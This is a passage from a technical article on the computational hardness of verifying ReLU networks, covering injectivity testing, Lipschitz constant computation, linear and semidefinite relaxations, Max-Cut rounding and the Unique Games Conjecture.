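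The graph problem is hard because it can encode the problem of coloring items red or blue so that no triple in a given list has only one color. Pairs of opposite arcs act as glue, since a set of arcs without directed cycles cannot contain both. Froese and colleagues glue vertices together into a red block, a blue block and a block for each item. A cycle of four arcs links each item's block to the red and blue blocks, so that the item's block can separate from one of them but not both. The item takes the color of the block it stays attached to. Further cycles, in a pair of gadgets for each triple, prevent all three items from staying attached to the same color.

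Deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is therefore coNP-complete. It remains coNP-complete even when every unit has at most two inputs, every non-zero weight is 1 or −1, and there are no constants.

### A search with d + 1 branches

One way to apply the criterion is to check every linear region, but a layer with m units and d inputs can have about m^d regions. With 1,000 units and 5 inputs, that is 10^15. Froese and colleagues found an algorithm that needs only about (d + 1)^d steps, each of which takes polynomial time. With 5 inputs, that is about 7,776 steps, regardless of the number of units.

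The algorithm looks for an input at which the units that are on have rank below d. It keeps a list of units that it assumes to be on, which is empty at the start, and proceeds as follows:

1. If the listed units have rank d, abandon this branch.
2. Ignore every unit whose weights are a combination of the listed ones, because it cannot raise the rank.
3. Use a linear program to look for an input at which the listed units are on and all the units not yet ignored are off. If there is one, the rank there is below d, so the layer is not injective.
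4. Otherwise, every input that fits the list turns on at least one more unit. Find at most d + 1 units such that one of them is always on, and start a branch for each by adding it to the list.

Each branch raises the rank by one, so the search is at most d levels deep. Each node has at most d + 1 branches, so the search tree has at most (d + 1)^d paths from root to leaf.

Step 4 depends on Helly's theorem. If a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of them have no common point. On a line, for example, if several intervals have no common point, two of them must be disjoint. Here the convex sets are the half-spaces where each remaining unit is off and the half-spaces where each listed unit is on. By step 3, they have no common point, so some d + 1 of them have none either. The remaining units among these d + 1 can't all be off at an input that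 fits the list, so they are the branches the algorithm needs. Linear programming finds them in polynomial time, because a contradiction between linear inequalities in d unknowns never needs more than d + 1 of them.

For the directed cycle above, no input turns all three units off, since that would require 0 < x₁ < x₂ < 0. Any two can be off together, so the algorithm needs all three branches. In the branch where the first unit is on, the linear program finds an input such as (1, −1), where the other two are off. The rank there is 1, so other inputs, such as (1.5, −0.5), give the same outputs, (2, 0, 0).

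For the two-way path, the first two units are enough, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be negative. If the first unit is on, the algorithm ignores the second, whose weights are the negatives of the first unit's. The third and fourth can't both be off, and adding either raises the rank to 2. The same happens if the second unit is on. All four branches end without a solution, so the layer is injective.

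### Injectivity of deeper networks

If every layer of a network is injective, so is the network. The converse is false, because a layer only has to be injective on the values the previous layer can produce. For example, suppose the first layer outputs a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the second outputs max(0, a) and max(0, b). The second layer is not injective on the whole plane, since it sends (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) to the same point. But the first layer never outputs a negative number, so the second layer leaves its outputs unchanged and the network is injective. Checking the layers one at a time can therefore prove that a network is injective, but cannot disprove it.

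For networks with linear outputs and two or more hidden layers, hardness follows from positivity. In their 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues take any network f and add an input t. The new network outputs x unchanged, together with

h(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) is zero or negative, h is strictly increasing in t, so the outputs determine t. If f(x) is positive, h falls between t = 0 and t = f(x) and takes the same value at t = −f(x) and t = f(x). The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. For example, the first triangle network of the previous section has f(1, 0, 0) = 1, and h is −1 at both t = −1 and t = 1.

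Injectivity is still in coNP for deep networks, because the two-pattern certificate works at any depth. Froese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that coNP membership was unclear in this case.

### From gradients to on-off patterns

A bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantees local robustness. If the original class leads another by 2 points at x₀, and the difference between their scores has a Lipschitz constant of 4, then no input less than 0.5 from x₀ can reverse their order. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) mentions other uses, such as certifying that a model treats similar people similarly.

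The constant depends on how we measure the change in the input, usually with an L_p distance. L₁ adds up the changes in all coordinates, L₂ is Euclidean distance, and L_∞, or the maximum norm, takes the largest change in any coordinate. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) stresses the need for good bounds under the maximum norm, which many robustness tests also use.

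In a linear region, a network with one output computes a·x plus a constant, where a is the gradient. If each coordinate of x can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to ε·(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). It changes by this much when each coordinate moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in a. The Lipschitz constant under the maximum norm is the largest value of |a₁| + … + |a_d| over all the regions. Two inputs in different regions can't give a higher ratio of output change to input change, because the line segment between them passes through finitely many regions and the output changes no faster than this in any of them.

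Software that computes gradients can give a wrong answer where regions meet. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. The PyTorch library takes the slope of max(0, z) to be 0 at z = 0, and therefore reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can't occur if the kinks of the units cross in a generic way, as they do for almost all choices of weights.

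Now consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₙ·max(0, wₙ·x + bₙ).

Unit k adds the list aₖ = uₖwₖ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. The gradient is therefore

y₁a₁ + … + yₙaₙ,

where yₖ is 1 if unit k is on and 0 if it is off. Each activation pattern chooses which of the fixed lists to add up.

It is hard to know which of the 2^n patterns occur. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, take the maximum over all of them and call it the formal global Lipschitz constant. A shorter name is the pattern bound. According to Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, most work on estimating Lipschitz constants is really about this quantity.

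The true constant is never higher than the pattern bound. Between any two values of z, the average slope of max(0, z) lies between 0 and 1. If the input changes by Δ, the network's output therefore changes by (y₁a₁ + … + yₙaₙ)·Δ, where each yₖ is a number from 0 to 1. The length of the vector in brackets is a convex function of the y's, so it reaches its maximum at some choice of y's that are all 0 or 1.

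### The infinity-to-1 norm and the cut norm

Put the lists a₁, …, aₙ side by side as the columns of a matrix A, with one row for each input. The sum |v₁| + … + |v_d| is the largest value of s₁v₁ + … + s_dv_d when each sᵢ can be 1 or −1. Under the maximum norm, the pattern bound is therefore the largest value of

the sum over all i and k of sᵢ·Aᵢₖ·yₖ,

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1 and each yₖ is 0 or 1. Two standard matrix norms differ from this only in the values that the variables can take:

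- The infinity-to-1 norm lets each sᵢ and each yₖ be 1 or −1. It is the largest possible sum of the absolute entries of Ay when no entry of y is larger than 1 in size.
- The cut norm lets each sᵢ and each yₖ be 0 or 1, and takes the largest absolute value of the sum. In other words, it looks for a set of rows and a set of columns such that the entries where they meet have a total as far from zero as possible.

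For the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the infinity-to-1 norm is 4, the pattern bound is 2 and the cut norm is 1. The infinity-to-1 norm is at most four times the cut norm, because a choice of signs splits the matrix into four blocks, and the cut norm bounds the sum of the entries in each block.

These norms are hard to compute because they can express Max-Cut. Given a graph, let A be the matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each vertex. The row for the edge between u and v has 1 in column u, −1 in column v and 0 elsewhere. If each vertex v has a label yᵥ of 0 or 1 depending on its side of a cut, the row's entry in Ay is yᵤ − yᵥ, which is 1 or −1 if the edge crosses the cut and 0 otherwise. The pattern bound is therefore the size of the maximum cut, and the infinity-to-1 norm is twice that. In 2004, Noga Alon and Assaf Naor used a reduction from Max-Cut to show that the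 infinity-to-1 norm is hard even to approximate closely.

The corresponding network has an input for each edge and a hidden unit for each vertex, the reverse of the cut networks in the previous section. For the ring of five vertices, it computes

max(0, x₁ − x₅) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₃ − x₂) + max(0, x₄ − x₃) + max(0, x₅ − x₄).

At (3, 0, 3, 2, 1), only the units for vertices 1 and 3 are on, and the output is (x₁ − x₅) + (x₃ − x₂). Raising x₁ and x₃ by a small ε and lowering x₂ and x₅ by ε raises the output by 4ε. The pattern bound is also 4, the size of the ring's maximum cut, so the Lipschitz constant under the maximum norm is exactly 4.

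Wang, Prakriya and Jha prove hardness by reduction from the cut norm. They build a network whose output weights are all 1 and whose hidden weights come from a given matrix, then add an extra input whose weight in each unit is the sum of that unit's other weights. For a given pattern, suppose the positive entries of the original gradient add up to P and the negative ones to −N. The original entries contribute P + N to the sum of absolute values, and the extra entry contributes |P − N|. The total is twice the larger of P and N, so the pattern bound is twice the cut norm. (The published definition of the cut norm omits the absolute value, but this step needs it.) The pattern bound is therefore MAXSNP-hard, which implies that, unless P = NP, there is some fixed percentage to within which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it. Semidefinite relaxations do guarantee an approximation within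 some constant factor.

### When the pattern bound is exact

The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its pattern bound is 2 because the bound allows both units to be on at once. The relative error can be unlimited. The six-unit network from the section on certificates outputs 0 for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its pattern bound under the maximum norm is 4. A guaranteed approximation of the pattern bound therefore does not guarantee an approximation of the true constant.

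The two are equal in at least two common cases. One is when the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent. The units' z values can then take any combination of values, so every pattern occurs. Linear independence is possible only with no more hidden units than inputs.

The bound is also exact if all the output weights have the same sign. Suppose they are positive, and let s be the signs that give the pattern bound. The best pattern for s turns on the units for which s·aₖ is positive. The same units are on at an input far enough from the origin in direction s, so this pattern occurs. (Units for which s·aₖ = 0 don't affect the total.) The network in Wang, Prakriya and Jha's proof has output weights of 1, so their result applies to the true Lipschitz constant as well as the pattern bound.

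They also trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and compared three ways of estimating the constant under the maximum norm:

| Hidden units | Product of the layers' constants | All patterns | Steepest of 200,000 sampled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 411.90 | 134.76 | 134.76 |
| 16 | 578.54 | 175.24 | 175.24 |
| 64 | 1,207.70 | too many | 253.89 |
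| 256 | 2,697.38 | too many | 306.98 |

Sampling can only give a lower bound, so its agreement with the pattern bound for 8 and 16 units shows that the pattern bound is exact to the precision given. This is expected because the images have 784 pixels, and a few hundred weight lists of that length are almost certain to be independent. Trying all the patterns took 4.8 seconds for 16 units, and at the same speed would take more than 40 million years for 64 units.

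Multiplying the layers' constants is fast, but it assumes that the worst case for one layer is also the worst case for the next. For the ring network above, the product is 2 × 5 = 10, while the true constant is 4. The gap grows quickly with depth. For a network with seven hidden layers, Wang, Prakriya and Jha obtained a product of about 82 million, but the steepest slope at any sampled input was 1,131. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses Lipschitz bounds to study heavily quantized language models, also calls the product significantly loose.

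With more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of on-off variables from different layers, and it becomes harder to tell how far the pattern bound is from the true Lipschitz constant. Wang, Prakriya and Jha left the size of that gap open.

### Hardness of computing the exact constant

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant of a one-hidden-layer network under Euclidean distance is NP-hard. The network with an input for each edge gives a short proof. Its gradient has an entry of 1 or −1 for each edge that crosses the cut, so the gradient's Euclidean length is the square root of the cut's size. The largest cut of the five-vertex ring has four edges, so the constant is √4 = 2. The same argument works for L_p with any p above 1, because only the exponent on the cut's size changes.

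It doesn't work for L₁, where the constant is the largest single entry of the gradient, which is 1 for every graph with an edge. The pattern bound is easy to compute for L₁. For each input, one sums the positive and negative entries in its row of A separately and keeps the total with the larger absolute value. If all the output weights have the same sign, the result is the exact constant. Otherwise, the pattern that gives this total may never occur.

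Froese and colleagues (with Christoph Hertrich and Moritz Stargalla) settled the remaining cases in their 2026 paper, whose extended version appeared in September. They proved that computing the constant of a one-hidden-layer network is NP-hard for every p above 0, including the maximum norm. Their reduction starts from a graph whose vertices have k colors, and asks whether it has k vertices, one of each color, that are all joined to each other. The proof goes as follows:

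1. The network has an input for each color, and each possible value of the input near a certain whole number stands for a vertex of that color.
2. For each color, part of the network outputs a spike of height 1 around each of these numbers and 0 elsewhere. For each pair of colors, another part outputs a spike wherever the two inputs stand for vertices joined by an edge. There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 parts in all. They can all be non-zero at the same input exactly when the graph has the k vertices.
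3. A further input y shifts all the others by T·y. When a part is on the slope of a spike, it now changes at a rate of 8T as y changes.
4. If the k vertices exist, there is an input where all T parts are rising at once, and the slope in the direction of y is 8T². If not, at least one part is flat at every input. Each of the others adds at most 8(T + 1) to the length of the gradient, so the constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8.

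For three colors, T is 6, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 288 if the three vertices exist and at most 280 otherwise. The proof covers every p because a change in y alone has the same length for every p. It also uses only k + 1 inputs, which matters for networks with few inputs.

For one hidden layer, exact computation therefore has the following complexity:

| Distance between inputs | Output weights all of one sign | Output weights of both signs |
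|---|---|---|
| L₁ (sum of the changes) | P | NP-hard |
| L₂ (Euclidean) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| L_∞ (largest change) | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Looking only at inputs near a given point does not make the hard cases easier. All the linear regions of a network without biases meet at the origin, so its Lipschitz constant on a tiny ball around the origin is the same as on the whole space.

### Hardness of approximating the constant

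Froese and colleagues point out that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for every L_p distance. Feeding a cut network f into one more ReLU unit gives a function that is 0 everywhere exactly when the graph has no positive cut. The function's Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 in that case and positive otherwise. A method that always approximated the constant within some factor, however large, would distinguish the two cases and so solve Positive Cut.

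Jordan and Dimakis had already proved a slightly weaker result for L₁ and L_∞ in 2020. They started from one of the hardest problems to approximate, maximum independent set, where the goal is to find the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within a factor of about N^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. If N is a million and c is 0.1, this factor is about 250,000, ignoring constants.

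Their theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026. The result still holds if P ≠ NP, because the hardness of approximating independent sets requires only that assumption. Froese and colleagues state the result as NP-hardness, without the hypothesis.

Since no fast method can offer a useful guarantee for all networks, Jordan and Dimakis wrote a program that computes the Lipschitz constant exactly for L₁ and L_∞ but may take exponential time. It represents each unit's on-off state by a 0-1 variable and adds linear constraints to rule out on-off patterns that do not occur. Stopping the program early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to work for very large image classifiers, but it can show how far off the faster estimates are on small ones.

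## How close a fast method can come to the true worst case

A fast method can verify an output bound without finding the network's exact maximum output, because any upper limit at or below the bound is enough. How often it succeeds depends on how far its limit lies above the true maximum. For example, the cut network of the five-vertex ring adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the ring's five edges, and its largest output on the unit box is 4. Standard linear methods prove that the output never exceeds 5. A semidefinite relaxation, which replaces numbers with vectors, lowers the limit to about 4.52, which is enough to verify a bound of 4.6. A bound of 4.2 also holds, but proving it requires a search through cases or a special argument such as parity, because neither method's limit is low enough.

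### Bounding one unit at a time

The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit can take. In the ring network, every hidden unit receives a z between −1 and 1, so it outputs a value between 0 and 1. The ten units, two for each edge, therefore give a bound of 10. Treating each |xᵢ − xⱼ| as a single operation with values from 0 to 1 lowers the bound to 5.

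The standard linear relaxation also gives 5, without special treatment of absolute values. It replaces the equation y = max(0, z) with three inequalities. If z lies between −1 and 1, they are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2.

The permitted pairs (z, y) form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU function on this range. All the conditions are now linear, so a linear program can maximize the output. The two units for an edge receive opposite values of z, so together they output at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, and the total for the five edges is at most 5.

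The relaxation overestimates the network's output at the all-halves input. Every z is 0 there, so every real unit outputs 0, and so does the network. The relaxation lets each of the ten units output ½, for a total of 5.

For any cut network with non-negative edge weights, this linear bound on the unit box equals the total edge weight. The true maximum is at least half of that, because setting each input to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip cuts half the total weight on average. The bound can be almost twice the true maximum. For the complete graph on 100 vertices with edges of weight 1, the bound is 4,950 and the largest cut is 2,500.

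Bound propagation is faster because it avoids solving a linear program. It chooses one line above and one line below each unit's graph and passes the resulting inequalities through the layers. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of such methods can do no better than the best relaxation that treats each unit separately. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that relaxation exactly on image classifiers, but the exact solutions did little to close the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could find.

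Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) tightened the relaxation of a single unit by considering the unit's inputs individually instead of only their weighted sum. For max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) on the unit box, the best upper bound of this kind is the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xⱼ. An edge can then contribute 1 only if xᵢ + xⱼ = 1. Around a ring of five, the bound still reaches 5, but only when every input is ½. The five edges can't all cross a cut at once, but the relaxation misses this because it treats each unit separately.

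Froese and colleagues cite two later papers on what convex relaxations can express. Baader and colleagues (2024) proved that relaxations bounding each unit separately can't exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes even the larger of two inputs. Mao and colleagues found that bounding several units jointly helps but still can't be exact for every network.

### From labels to vectors

Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a better relaxation for Max-Cut in 1995. Give each vertex a label sᵢ of 1 or −1, depending on its side of the cut. An edge then contributes (1 − sᵢsⱼ)/2, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The relaxation replaces each label with a vector vᵢ of length 1, in as many dimensions as necessary, and each product with a dot product:

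maximize the sum over all edges of wᵢⱼ·(1 − vᵢ·vⱼ)/2.

Any cut is still allowed, since its labels can serve as vectors on a single line, so the optimum is never below the largest cut. The problem is also much easier to solve. The matrix of dot products only has to be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues) and have 1s on its diagonal, and the objective is linear in its entries. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

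In the ring, neighboring vectors should point in directions as different as possible. The best arrangement puts all five vectors in a plane, each turned 144 degrees from the one before. Each edge then contributes (1 − cos 144°)/2 ≈ 0.9045, so the five edges total about 4.52.

There is also a short proof that nothing exceeds this value. The weight of a cut in the ring is a quarter of

(s₁ − s₂)² + (s₂ − s₃)² + … + (s₅ − s₁)².

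That sum is at most 3.618 times s₁² + … + s₅², where 3.618 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the sum. The labels' squares add up to 5, so no cut weighs more than 3.618 × 5/4 ≈ 4.52. The slicing formula for cut networks extends this limit to every real input in the unit box, which proves "at most 4.6".

On the complete graph with 100 vertices, the semidefinite bound is exactly 2,500, where the linear one was 4,950.

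### Random hyperplanes and the ratio 0.878

Goemans and Williamson turned the vectors back into a cut by choosing a random hyperplane through the origin and dividing the vertices into two groups according to which side their vectors lie on. The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, because it meets their plane in a line that is equally likely to point in any direction over a half-turn, and it separates them only when that line passes between them.

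An edge at angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation and θ/π to the average weight of the random cut. The guarantee is the lowest possible ratio of the second to the first:

| Angle θ | Share of the relaxation, (1 − cos θ)/2 | Chance of separation, θ/π | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

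The minimum ratio is about 0.8786, at an angle of about 133.6 degrees. Every edge's ratio is at least this large, so the random cut's average weight is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's optimum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the weight of the largest cut. The argument needs non-negative weights because it adds up inequalities edge by edge.

For the ring, the average cut weight is 5 × 0.8 = 4. No cut weighs more than 4, so every random hyperplane gives a maximum cut.

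A verifier can use both the relaxation and the rounding. Suppose the relaxation gives an upper bound B on the network's output, and the rounding gives an input whose output is A. The claim that the output is at most t is proved if t is at least B and refuted if t is below A. For any t in between, neither result settles the claim. In the ring, A is 4 and B is 4.52, so the claim is unsettled for t = 4.2.

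The gap can be much smaller when a graph is close to bipartite, meaning that some cut contains almost all of its edges. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the largest cut contains a fraction 1 − ε of the edges, rounding produces a cut that contains, on average, a fraction of about 1 − (2/π)√ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 93.6% of the edges.

### Hardness from 16/17 down to 0.878

No one has improved on 0.878 for general graphs, and for a long time it was unclear whether anyone could. Johan Håstad took the first large step toward an answer in a 2001 paper on systems of equations such as x + y + z = 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and only whether the sum is even or odd matters. Random values satisfy half of the equations on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can hold at once from systems in which at most slightly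 more than half can.

Trevisan, Sorkin, Sudan and Williamson designed small graphs that turn each equation into a piece of a Max-Cut problem. On average, a piece adds 8.5 to the cut if its equation holds and 7.5 if it fails. The maximum cut is therefore about 8.5 per equation if almost all the equations can hold, and about 8 if only half can. The ratio is 8/8.5 = 16/17, or about 0.941, so it is NP-hard to guarantee a cut larger than that fraction of the maximum.

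In August 2026, the problem page *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* (2026) still listed 16/17, or about 0.941, as the best unconditional hardness result for approximating Max-Cut. For ratios between 0.878 and 0.941, hardness depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a graph whose vertices must each receive one of k colors. Each edge has a rule that matches the colors at its two ends, so that the color of either end determines the color of the other. Max-Cut is the case with two colors and the rule that the ends must differ. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find such a coloring by choosing a color for one vertex and following the rules to the rest, trying all k starting colors if necessary. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, the problem becomes hard when even a few rules must fail: for any small positive ε and δ,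 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell games where all but a fraction ε of the rules can hold from games where at most a fraction δ can.

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut if the conjecture is true. Their reduction works roughly as follows:

1. Replace each vertex of the game with a hypercube that has 2^k corners, where each corner is a list of k bits.
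2. Join corners at random in such a way that each bit differs between the two ends with probability 0.845.
3. A color for the original vertex corresponds to cutting the cube according to one bit. Such a cut contains 84.5% of the edges.
4. A cut that depends only slightly on each bit, such as the one between lists with mostly 1s and lists with mostly 0s, contains at most about 74.2%. This is the Majority Is Stablest theorem.

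If the game has a good coloring, the graph therefore has a cut containing about 84.5% of its edge weight. If every coloring is bad, no choice of bits is consistent from cube to cube, and no cut contains much more than 74.2%. These two percentages are from the worst row of the rounding table, and their ratio is 0.878.

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every constraint problem of this type. Under the conjecture, if the natural semidefinite relaxation overestimates the optimum of any instance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better approximation ratio than the ratio of that instance's optimum to the relaxation's value. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, used this theorem to show that, under the same conjecture, no such algorithm can achieve the obvious target of 7/8 for satisfying as many clauses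 as possible. They found a set of clauses whose optimum is slightly less than 7/8 of the relaxation's value.

### The proofs of October 2026

OpenAI proved the conjecture in a paper dated September 23, 2026, and released on October 6. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states that, for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, a deterministic polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas into unique games with a fixed number of colors. If the formula is satisfiable, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules can hold at once, and if it is unsatisfiable, at most a fraction δ can.

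In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) describes the main new device as a nonlinear code for colors with a matching kind of random noise. The noise rarely changes the color that a correct decoder reads, but it disturbs other functions so much that an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra can handle what remains. A formal version in the proof checker Lean covers the full statement in 475 files. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, calls the construction "a completely new bizarre code" in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*.

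A second paper from the same release proves, without assuming the conjecture, that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard for Max-Cut, even on simple graphs whose edges all have weight 1.

The largest output of a cut network on the unit box is the weight of the largest cut. So when the edge weights are non-negative, a polynomial-time method can guarantee 0.878 of the true maximum, but no more unless P = NP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, no constants and only weights of 1 and −1.

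It also means that a safety margin doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Suppose the edge weights of a cut network add up to 1,000, and an engineer wants to know whether the output can exceed 800. The problem is NP-hard even if the maximum is guaranteed to be either at least 844 or at most 743.

The theorem rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An older algorithm by Arora, Barak and Steurer finds good colorings for unique games in less than exponential time. Xie points out that the two results are compatible because the new reduction enlarges the problem so much.

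Suppose each vertex of the graph has at most d edges, so that each input of the network feeds at most 2d hidden units. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) improves the guarantee slightly for such graphs, to 0.878 plus an amount of order 1/(d log d). The algorithm starts from the same random hyperplane, then nudges all the vertices at once, each toward the side that its neighbors' positions favor. These moves interfere on an edge only if both of its ends change sides, which is rare enough to preserve the improvement when the nudges are small.

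Raghavendra had conjectured that a much larger gain, of order 1/√d, was possible. Buhai and colleagues ruled this out by proving that no polynomial-time algorithm can gain more than order (log² d)/d. Their proof relied on the Unique Games Conjecture and the assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Only the second is still an assumption.

### Output weights of both signs

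The 0.878 guarantee does not hold when edge weights can be negative. No other fraction can be guaranteed either, even one in a million or one that shrinks as the network grows, because a fast method with such a guarantee could be used to decide Positive Cut. The same argument rules out fast methods that return an upper bound within a fixed factor of the true value.

Froese and colleagues state the result for the maximum of a ReLU network over any region defined by linear inequalities, and it holds even with a single hidden layer.

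The two triangles from the section on graph cuts show how the relaxations behave.

| Largest output on the unit box | Weights 3, −2, −2 | Weights 3, −4, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 3 |
| Max-Cut semidefinite relaxation | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| True value | 1 | 0 |

The linear relaxation gives the same value for both triangles. At inputs that are all equal, it counts the positive edge at its full weight and subtracts nothing for the negative ones. The semidefinite relaxation does better but still gives a positive value for the second triangle. It places the third vector halfway between the other two, where the short distances along the two negative edges subtract less than the long distance along the positive edge adds. The ratio of its bound to the true value therefore has no limit, even though the bound is off by only a third.

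A weaker guarantee survives. Let N be the total size of the negative weights, so that no output on the box can be below −N. Goemans and Williamson showed that if M is the true maximum and B is the relaxation's bound, then

M + N ≥ 0.878·(B + N).

The ratio still holds if we measure outputs from the lowest conceivable value instead of from zero. The bound is too high by at most about 12% of B + N. This guarantee is useful for a network with a few small negative weights. But if large positive and negative weights nearly cancel, as they often do in trained networks, the possible error can be many times larger than the output.

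### The distance to the nearest bad input

Robustness tools often report a radius instead of an output bound. The radius is the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different class, and it is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance for deep networks with n units. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates. For 10,000 units, the factor is about 9.

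The proof starts from the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Choosing a set corresponds to changing an input, so a small cover corresponds to a small change that alters the network's classification.

Cut networks give a stronger limit with only one hidden layer. In the construction for local robustness, the class changes within distance ε if the graph has a positive cut and never changes otherwise. Any approximation of the distance to the nearest class change, however rough, would have to be finite in the first case and infinite in the second, so it would reveal whether the graph has a positive cut.

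In practice, the same paper's fast methods came far closer to the true worst case than the theorem guarantees. On small digit classifiers, they certified radii one-third to one-half as large as the exact distances computed by Katz and colleagues' Reluplex program, and they ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Semidefinite programs for ReLU networks

The Max-Cut relaxation only applies to networks that come from graphs. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang extended the idea to trained classifiers, first for networks with one hidden layer. They used a semidefinite bound both during and after training, and produced a digit classifier with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not raise its test error above 35%.

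In a second paper that year, they encoded the ReLU function itself. Wang and colleagues describe the method in their 2023 paper on quadratic programs. The equation z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions keep z at or above the ReLU graph, and the third forces z to equal either 0 or y. Quadratic constraints can also describe a box or ball of allowed inputs. For example, x(x − 1) ≤ 0 keeps an input between 0 and 1. The whole verification problem can therefore be written exactly as a quadratic program.

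Solving that program is as hard as verification. The relaxation uses the matrix of pairwise products of all the variables and the constant 1. Every condition is linear in the entries of this matrix, except the requirement that it have rank 1. Dropping only that requirement leaves a semidefinite program in which a vector replaces each number, as in Max-Cut.

For the ring network, however, this general program gives a bound of about 4.76, compared with 4.52 from the Max-Cut relaxation, so it can't prove that the output is at most 4.6. Its conditions allow the two units for an edge to reach a combined output equal to the length of the difference between two vectors, each of which lies in a ball of diameter 1. The best arrangement is again the five-pointed star, where each difference has length sin 72° ≈ 0.951. The Max-Cut relaxation adds up the squares of these lengths, about 0.905 each. This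 is valid because, by the slicing formula, some input of zeros and ones gives the largest output, and at such inputs |xᵢ − xⱼ| equals its own square. A general verifier doesn't use this fact, so it adds up the lengths without squaring them.

The general program still has a guarantee for cut networks without negative weights. A random hyperplane separates two unit vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, which is at least (2/π) sin(θ/2). The true maximum is therefore at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the program's bound.

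| Method | Bound for the ring | Truth as a share of the bound, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on each ReLU unit | 10 | 25% |
| Linear relaxation | 5 | 50% |
| Semidefinite program for ReLU networks | 4.76 | 64% |
| Max-Cut semidefinite relaxation | 4.52 | 87.8% |
| Exact search | 4 | 100% |

The last column covers cut networks on the unit box with non-negative edge weights. A program that searches through cases can start from any of these bounds, and a tighter bound usually leaves it fewer cases to examine.

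### Grothendieck's constant and Lipschitz bounds

For the Lipschitz constant of a one-hidden-layer network, the guarantee comes from Alexander Grothendieck's 1956 work on the geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces. The previous section expressed the pattern bound (the steepest slope over all on-off patterns, including impossible ones) as the largest value of a sum of sᵢ·Aᵢₖ·yₖ. When each sᵢ and yₖ is 1 or −1, this largest value is the infinity-to-1 norm of the matrix A. Grothendieck proved that replacing the signs with unit vectors, and their products with dot products, raises the largest value by at most a fixed factor, however large the matrix is. The smallest such factor is Grothendieck's constant, K, which is known to lie between 1.67 and 1.783.

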